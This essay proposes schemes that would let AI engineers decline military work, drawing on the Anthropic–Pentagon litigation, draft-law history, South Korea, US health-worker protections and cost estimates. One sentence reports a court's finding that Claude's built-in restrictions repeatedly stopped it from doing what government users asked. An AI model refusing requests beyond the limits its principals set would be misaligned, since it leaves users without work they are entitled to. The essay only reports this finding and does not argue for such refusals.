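In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model after delivering it. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who had written its justification emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that no law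 allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with the company on matters unrelated to defence. She noted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

The Washington judges treated the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that weighing the risks was up to the president and the defence secretary.

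Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about whether their tools will work. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor from doing any business with the company. Similarly, an employer who can't use an engineer because of her objections may stop employing her, but telling all its suppliers not to hire her would go much further.

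On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law stands until the court decides.

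### When the objector is a company

The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 let conscientious objectors do civilian work, but it gave companies no exemption for conscience. Another section let the government place compulsory orders with factories and seize any that refused. Today's draft law still contains a similar power.

Part of the reason is that nobody has a good way to test a company's sincerity. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse on religious grounds to pay for some contraceptives in its staff's health insurance, but nobody disputed the owners' sincerity, and the law the Court applied protects only religion. A large AI company has thousands of staff and many investors, who may not share any convictions. Its managers can also drop the company's convictions, as Google's did when they removed its weapons pledge.

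A draft board would look at what the claimant had risked. Anthropic does fairly well by that standard. It kept its two limits after Hegseth had told it the consequences of refusing, and it later estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Pentagon officials accused it of using the negotiations for publicity, and the government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen. Publicity can make money for a company, as it rarely does for a man facing a draft board, so the accusation is not absurd, but it does not show that Anthropic was insincere.

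Companies have no alternative service either. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and was willing to keep doing nearly everything else the military wanted, which is more than most objectors in CPS offered. No official was required to accept this as a substitute, and there was no procedure for doing so.

A company's refusal also hurts people who had no part in the decision, whereas an engineer who refuses a task bears most of the consequences herself. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Contractors that had built Claude into their products faced having to rebuild them. Anthropic's own staff include people who may think the Pentagon was right, and their jobs depended on the outcome too.

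The strongest argument against giving companies a right of conscience is that the only supplier of some capability could veto a policy that elected officials had chosen. Accommodating one engineer doesn't give her that power, because the state can find another. What Hegseth told Anthropic weakens this argument in its case, because he said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

Protecting companies would not protect engineers whose employers accept the work. Anthropic's limits shielded its staff from work on autonomous killing, but not those at OpenAI and Google, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

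### Technical work as military service in South Korea

Most countries with conscription treat an engineer like any other recruit. South Korea requires nearly all able-bodied men to serve, but since the 1970s it has let some of them work in industry or research instead. The government wanted to build up its industries and keep its scientists from leaving the country.

Under South Korea's scheme for researchers, a man with a master's degree or a doctorate can spend three years at an approved university, public or private laboratory instead of about 18 months in the army. A second scheme places men with technical qualifications in approved firms, including software companies and arms makers. The employer pays their wages, and the military authorities check that they are doing the approved work. A man who leaves without permission may be returned to ordinary conscription.

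This shows that a state can run this kind of arrangement for decades, and that it can count work for a for-profit company as service, which American alternative service rules would not allow. It also shows how dependent the men become on their employers. Someone who needs his boss's approval to stay out of the army will find it hard to complain about unpaid overtime, let alone about a project he finds immoral.

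Objectors can't easily use either scheme, because the men in them still have to complete a few weeks of basic military training, including rifle training, and then belong to the reserves. Jehovah's Witnesses, who make up most of the country's objectors, have gone to prison for refusing that training even when the rest of their service would have been civilian. A selective or use-specific objector could accept the training and then look for a laboratory whose work he approved of, but he would be admitted on his qualifications, and nobody would ask about his conscience.

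In South Korea, a computer scientist who accepts a few weeks of rifle training can spend his three years of service doing research at an ordinary salary, while a recognised objector spends the same time working in a prison. South Korea could let recognised objectors join the research scheme without the rifle training. Don DeVault asked Selective Service for much the same thing in 1944.

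## What an alternative service scheme for AI engineers would look like

Existing arrangements suggest three designs: one for engineers who stay with their employer, one for those who leave, and one for those who face a government order. All three raise the same practical questions.

| | Right to transfer | Support for people who leave | Civilian AI work in place of compelled work |
|---|---|---|---|
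| Who decides | Her manager, with appeal to a small panel | The trustees of a fund | A civilian board |
| Substitute | Another project of similar standing | A job at a firm that agrees to keep her off military work | AI work for a public body or charity |
| Who pays | Her employer | Donors, unions or former colleagues | The body she works for, with help from the state |
| Pay and promotion | Same salary and grade | She may lose both | An officer's salary, and her old job back afterwards |
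| Record of a use-specific objection | A statement on file before the work arrives | A clause in her new contract | The board's written decision, naming the use |

### A right to transfer

An AI company could already give its engineers the right to transfer off military work by adding a clause to their employment contracts. Microsoft's 2018 offer of "talent mobility" lacked most of what the clause would need, including a deadline for the move and a guarantee of pay.

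The engineer would file a short statement when she joined, or when the company's business changed. She would name the use she refuses and give examples of related work she would still do. For an objector to autonomous weapons, a letter from faith leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) comes close to a suitable limit. The faith leaders want a human decision before any weapon completes a lethal act, but would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous. An engineer could adopt their rule and say whether she accepts the exceptions.

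If an engineer's manager thought a project fell outside her statement of objection, a panel of three could decide within ten working days, and she would do other work in the meantime. One member could come from the staff, one from another division and one from outside the company. The panel would not need to judge her sincerity, since few engineers would gain anything by pretending to object.

Human resources should keep the statements and tell managers only which projects each engineer should not be assigned to. A list of employees' views on war would interest a defence customer, and some engineers would not sign a statement that their managers could read.

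A company can guarantee a salary more easily than a promotion. But it could compare objectors' careers after two years with those of people who changed teams for other reasons, and publish the result if there were enough objectors to keep individuals from being identified.

A union could negotiate the same terms, but it would need narrower wording than the DeepMind organisers used. They asked to withdraw from technology that "may" help governments kill civilians or conduct surveillance, a description that covers Gemini. Few American engineers could do this now. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with 10% in other industries.

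### What American health workers can refuse

The third route is a law like the one the United States already has for hospitals. In 1972 a federal judge ordered a Catholic hospital in Montana to let a doctor sterilise a patient. The following year, months after *Roe v. Wade* legalised abortion nationally, Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. It bars institutions that receive certain federal health funds from dismissing health workers, or denying them promotion, for refusing to take part in an abortion or sterilisation because of their religious beliefs or moral convictions. A later provision lets staff at institutions with federal grants for medical research refuse any research activity on the same grounds.

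Three features of the protection for medical staff would suit AI companies. It covers moral convictions as well as religious ones. It protects doctors who have performed lawful abortions as well as those who refuse to. And it has no exception for undue hardship, so a hospital can't defend dismissing a nurse by showing that accommodating her was expensive. Congress could attach similar terms to defence contracts, so that a company selling AI to the Pentagon could not penalise engineers for declining that work or for doing it.

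The weak point is enforcement. Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo told Mount Sinai Hospital in New York when it hired her as a nurse that she would not assist at abortions. In 2009 her supervisors ordered her to assist at one, and she said they threatened her with disciplinary charges. A federal appeals court rejected her suit the next year because the Church Amendments do not let individuals sue. She had to rely on the federal health department, which investigated, and the hospital eventually changed its procedures.

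The department's enforcement has varied with the administration. In 2019 it accused a Vermont hospital of making a nurse take part in an abortion against her will, and in December 2020 the government sued. The next administration dropped the case seven months later. An engineer would be in an even weaker position if she had to rely on the Pentagon to enforce her rights against its own supplier, so an AI law should let her sue her employer.

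In 2011 a group of New Jersey nurses sued their hospital after it told them to help with abortion patients. The settlement let them keep their posts and refuse the work. They would have to help only in a life-threatening emergency when no willing colleague was available, and only until one arrived. An AI company could copy that exception for emergencies such as a fault in a system protecting people from incoming missiles.

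Hospitals have also had trouble deciding what counts as assisting. A federal rule issued in 2019 would have protected people who only scheduled the appointment. A judge struck it down before it took effect, partly because the department had exaggerated the problem. The department had reported 343 complaints in a year, but only about 20 concerned these laws, and many of the others were about vaccination. So few complaints from a workforce of millions suggests that a right to refuse need not cause many disputes. It could also mean that nurses don't know about the law or see little point in complaining to Washington.

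### The bishop and the bomb factory

A transfer can't help someone who no longer wants to work for the company. Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, Texas, tried to help such people in 1981. The Pantex plant, 17 miles from the city, was the final assembly point for American nuclear warheads. In U.S. Catholic's *Let's drop the bomb*, he recalled that a deacon who worked there had come with his wife to ask whether the job was morally acceptable. That August the White House approved the assembly of neutron bombs at Pantex, and Matthiesen publicly urged the workers to resign and look for peaceful work.

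The bishop created a Solidarity Peace Fund to support workers who left Pantex, and he gave $10,000 to Catholic Family Service, a charity that already counselled job-seekers. Many Pantex workers responded by cancelling their donations to the United Way, which helped fund the charity. According to The Battalion's *Charity continues job counseling* (1982), none of the United Way's money paid for the counselling. The charity returned the bishop's $10,000 anyway, but said it would keep advising Pantex workers, several of whom had called. It still lost its United Way grant, which Time's *U.S. bishops tackle El Salvador, nukes, poverty and abortion* put at $61,000 a year.

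Only one Pantex worker resigned, according to *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, a scholarly history of the plant's relations with its neighbours. He was Eloy Ramos, a father of four, who said he felt "honored to be the first to quit", according to National Catholic Reporter's *Matthiesen, antinuclear activist-bishop, dies at 88*. National unemployment had reached 9.8%. Pantex had 2,500 workers, Holley (1982) reported in *How Much Is Enough?*, so the $10,000 came to $4 each.

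A bigger fund might have helped a few more people leave, but most of the workers probably didn't want to. The work paid well, and many were proud of it. Matthiesen's money went through a charity that depended on donations from the people he was asking to quit, and it could not continue once they were angry. A fund for AI engineers would have the same weakness if its donors held shares in AI companies.

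Engineers who left weapons work in Boston had a better arrangement. High Technology Professionals for Peace, founded in April 1981, opened a non-profit employment agency that made its first placements in late 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *When conscience and defense jobs collide*. Firms that hired through it had to promise never to place the person in a division with military contracts. The article doesn't give the number of placements, so it's unclear how well the agency worked, but the promise dealt with a problem AI engineers also have, since a person who leaves one company over a military contract may find that her next employer signs one a year later.

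A company that promises "never" may later change owners, so a modern version of the clause should also state what the company owes if it breaks the promise. Six months' pay would be reasonable. The clause could cover a single use, such as autonomous weapons, if that is all the engineer objects to.

Most AI engineers would need the agency more than the money. A fund that replaced half of a $400,000 salary for six months would cost $100,000 a person, or $1 million a year for ten people, and much of that would go to people with savings. The fund would do more good if it served support staff and junior employees first. Foreign engineers on the most common American work visa generally have 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, so they need a list of firms ready to sponsor them.

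Churches are obvious sponsors for such a fund and have spoken out about military AI. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document, declaring it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI (PBS, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*). Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, reads it as asking everyone, including AI developers, to help build peace. In June the World Council of Churches signed a statement calling on companies and states to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it (Ecumenical News, *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*). No church seems to have started a fund for AI staff yet, but the encyclical may help a Catholic engineer in an American court, because she can now cite her church's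 teaching as well as her own conviction.

### Civilian AI work in place of compelled work

The third design would matter only if a government drafted engineers for their skills or ordered their company to build something. Congress would first have to change the draft law, which recognises only objectors to all war. It could follow Australia's approach and excuse people only from what they object to.

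A board of civilians would then decide whether her objection was sincere and what it covered. An engineer who refused all military work would go to a public hospital system, a weather service or a university. One who objected only to a particular use of her work might stay in the armed forces and work on supply, medicine or the defence of computer networks. The board would put the excluded use in writing, and she could appeal if an officer assigned her to that use under another name.

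The programme that began in 1952 let objectors earn ordinary wages, which worked because hospital wages were modest. An AI researcher earning $400,000 a year while other conscripts lived on army pay would cause the resentment that General Hershey feared. The researcher should earn about what a drafted engineer would earn as an officer, serve no longer than a conscript, and have the right to return to her old job, a right the men in CPS lacked.

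The state would also have to provide computers. An AI researcher without access to thousands of chips may be as badly placed as Don DeVault was with his laboratory in the barracks at Germfask. A government rationing chips in wartime would be reluctant to spare them, so the researcher might have to do ordinary software work for a hospital instead.

If the government gave its order to the company, the simplest protection would be a clause in the order letting the company move objectors off the work, as long as it told the government and made reasonable efforts to replace them.

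### What it would cost a laboratory of 1,000

Suppose that 8% of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers object to military work. A military project with 50 engineers would then have four who need to transfer. If each loses three months' output while learning a new job, the laboratory loses one engineer-year. If all four resign instead and each takes nine months to replace, it loses three engineer-years.

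This assumes that somebody can take over the military posts without losing any working time. If four colleagues have to swap places with the objectors and also lose three months each, the transfers use up two engineer-years, which is still less than the company would lose from four resignations. But the company may not expect all four to resign. Refusing the requests would lose less work than arranging swaps if fewer than two thirds of the objectors left, and at Pantex hardly anyone did. An employer that cares only about output therefore needs a reason to think its engineers will leave, and the scarcity of engineers provides one. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it hasn't laid anyone off in years.

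The numbers change if the company also supplies its general-purpose model to the armed forces. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 engineers work on that shared model, and 72 of them object. Another 50 engineers do neither military nor shared work, and on the same assumption four of them also object. That leaves at most 46 who could swap places with objectors, if they agreed and the skills matched, so at least 26 of the 72 would have no one to swap with.

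| | 50 on a military project | 900 on a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors | 4 | 72 |
| Places for them elsewhere | Plenty | 46 at most |
| Cost if they swap, in engineer-years | 2 | 23 for the 46 who can |
| Cost if all resign, in engineer-years | 3 | 54 |

Many of the 72 may not need to move, though. If only a quarter object to improving a model that the armed forces also use, and the rest would refuse only direct military work, then 18 people would need new posts, which the company could probably find. The company could learn from written statements how many people needed to move before anyone had to resign.

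### Can a government spare them?

The American government has complained about a shortage of AI specialists for years. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress to study AI and national security called the shortage the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI. Officials can argue that few people know how to train the best models, that China is unlikely to let its own specialists opt out, and that a weapon built by less capable engineers may kill more civilians.

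In a war for national survival this would be a powerful argument, and the third design partly accounts for it by keeping use-specific objectors at work for the armed forces. The argument is weaker in peacetime, when a project routinely loses about four people out of 50 each year to ordinary job changes. An objector forced to stay may also be a liability. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise researchers who can't avoid military money to look for collective ways to "sabotage" military agendas, and a programme manager should want anyone who follows that advice to work elsewhere.

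An exemption might help with recruitment. In the 2020 survey by Aiken and colleagues for Georgetown's CSET, around 40% of respondents said they would be more willing to work on Pentagon projects that were defensive or had stronger commitments to safety and privacy. The survey was small and did not cover a right to refuse, but some engineers would plausibly join a defence project more readily if they knew they could leave it without leaving the company.

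The economist Lloyd Dumas argued in 1982 that military work drained talent from civilian industry. The Texas Observer (1982) reports his estimate that between a third and a half of American engineers and scientists had worked full-time on military projects for about 30 years, while civilian industry fell behind. Other estimates of the share were much lower, and some military research, including the early internet, later proved very useful to civilians. The argument is even weaker for general-purpose models, since the same improvement serves military and civilian users. But it does apply to engineers who adapt models for classified networks, because they could be adapting them for hospitals instead.

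### Too many claims, and the colleagues who remain

Employers fear that one exemption will lead to hundreds. The Postal Service and Munich's transport company both predicted this, and the court in Munich accepted the prediction. An AI company has better grounds for it than either, because almost anyone on its staff could object to a shared model. A customer might also hesitate to rely on a supplier whose engineers could leave a project at any time.

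The company can meet most of this by guaranteeing accommodation only for work with an identifiable military purpose, and promising only to try to accommodate people who object to the shared model. It can also require objectors to file statements in advance, so that managers know how many there are before they bid for a contract. If 30 of the 50 people a project needed had already filed one, managers would know that the company couldn't staff the work, and its directors and the customer ought to know that too.

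Colleagues have a separate complaint about workload. If four people leave a team of 50 and nobody replaces them, the other 46 each have about 9% more to do. They may also feel that the objectors have called them killers. And if the people with doubts leave, nobody remains on the team to say that a target list looks wrong.

Italy has had serious problems with conscientious objection to abortion. A 1978 law lets health workers refuse to take part in abortions by filing a declaration, normally within a month of starting the job. The declaration lapses if they later take part in one outside an emergency. More than 60% of Italian gynaecologists have filed one. Some of the rest complain that abortions take up most of their time and hurt their careers, and in parts of the country patients have to travel to find a willing doctor. Some of the objectors are surely avoiding unpopular, repetitive work.

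Military AI could go the same way if the work became unpopular in the profession, although it now often brings money and interesting problems. A company should replace people who transfer and protect those who stay from abuse, as the Church Amendments protect doctors who perform abortions. It could also give objectors a fair share of the dull civilian work, such as being on call at weekends. The comparison of careers after two years should show whether this has become a penalty. Losing doubters from military projects is harder to fix. An engineer who worries about targeting errors may do more good by staying, and a company should never press her to transfer.

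### Whether an exemption weakens dissent

Many activists would oppose all three designs. They can argue that an exemption moves the people most likely to resist a project to pleasant work elsewhere and leaves the project unchanged. The 4,000 Google employees who signed the Maven letter wanted the contract to end, and hardly any of them worked on it. If Google had promised that none of them would ever have to, some would probably have stopped protesting. The absolutists of the 1940s made a similar charge against CPS.

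*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) proposes a collective alternative. Universities, funders and other institutions would give a committee the power to block the transfer or deployment of research. The committee could act only on triggers such as credible evidence of military use or a breach of international law. Its decisions could be appealed, and the institution could not retaliate against committee members. People monitored by surveillance systems would sit on the committee with the same voting power as technical experts. The paper warns of "ethics laundering", in which an institution documents its concerns so thoroughly that the paperwork replaces a decision. A company's scheme for transferring objectors to other work could easily become an example if the company advertised it in its annual report.

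The paper supports the proposal with a small mathematical model. Each competitor gains some prestige from restraint but loses military money and incurs a penalty that rises with the square of its restraint. With the paper's default numbers, competitors settle at 15% of full restraint when it is voluntary. The model assumes that a veto raises restraint to whatever level the committee enforces, so it illustrates why voluntary restraint is fragile but doesn't show that anybody would obey a veto. Google's reported contract with the Pentagon disclaims any right to veto lawful operations, and a company that signed such a contract is unlikely to give a committee a veto.

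The activists are right that an exemption won't stop a project, but it doesn't prevent anyone from campaigning either. Someone who transfers stays at the company and can sign the next letter or vote for the union, whereas the union drive at DeepMind lost a supporter when Liguori resigned. The risk is that a company will grant transfers in exchange for silence. A good scheme would forbid that and publish how many people had declined each project. That number might also influence directors who would ignore a petition.

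The Pantex case suggests that leaving and speaking out can have quite different effects. Bishop Matthiesen's appeal persuaded almost nobody at the plant to leave, but it made national news, and the other bishops of Texas unanimously backed him. By his account, some people later credited their statement with prompting the American bishops' 1983 national letter on nuclear weapons. In that letter the bishops still accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being, although Matthiesen and many others had wanted to condemn the weapons outright.

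### Why excuse someone who can resign?

An engineer earning $400,000 a year can resign, live on her savings and have another offer within weeks. A warehouse worker who dislikes loading ammunition has far less choice and no alternative service scheme, so it seems odd to begin with the people who need help least. Accommodating the engineer would also cost her employer money and leave colleagues to take on her work.

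This is a good argument against giving well-paid engineers a special legal right, but a much weaker one against a right for everyone who works on military contracts, including warehouse workers. The Church Amendments protect nurses and technicians as well as surgeons, and an AI law could cover the people who label images for targeting software, most of whom earn little. These labelers would probably use the right more than the engineers would.

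It also leaves the contractual version untouched. An engineer who can resign can also ask for a transfer clause before she signs, and the employer can refuse. If four transfers cost the company less than four resignations, it has no reason to insist that she prove her conviction by leaving. At Pantex, where resignation was the only proof the employer accepted, a deacon took his doubts to his bishop and 2,499 people kept working, some of them perhaps still unsure whether they should.
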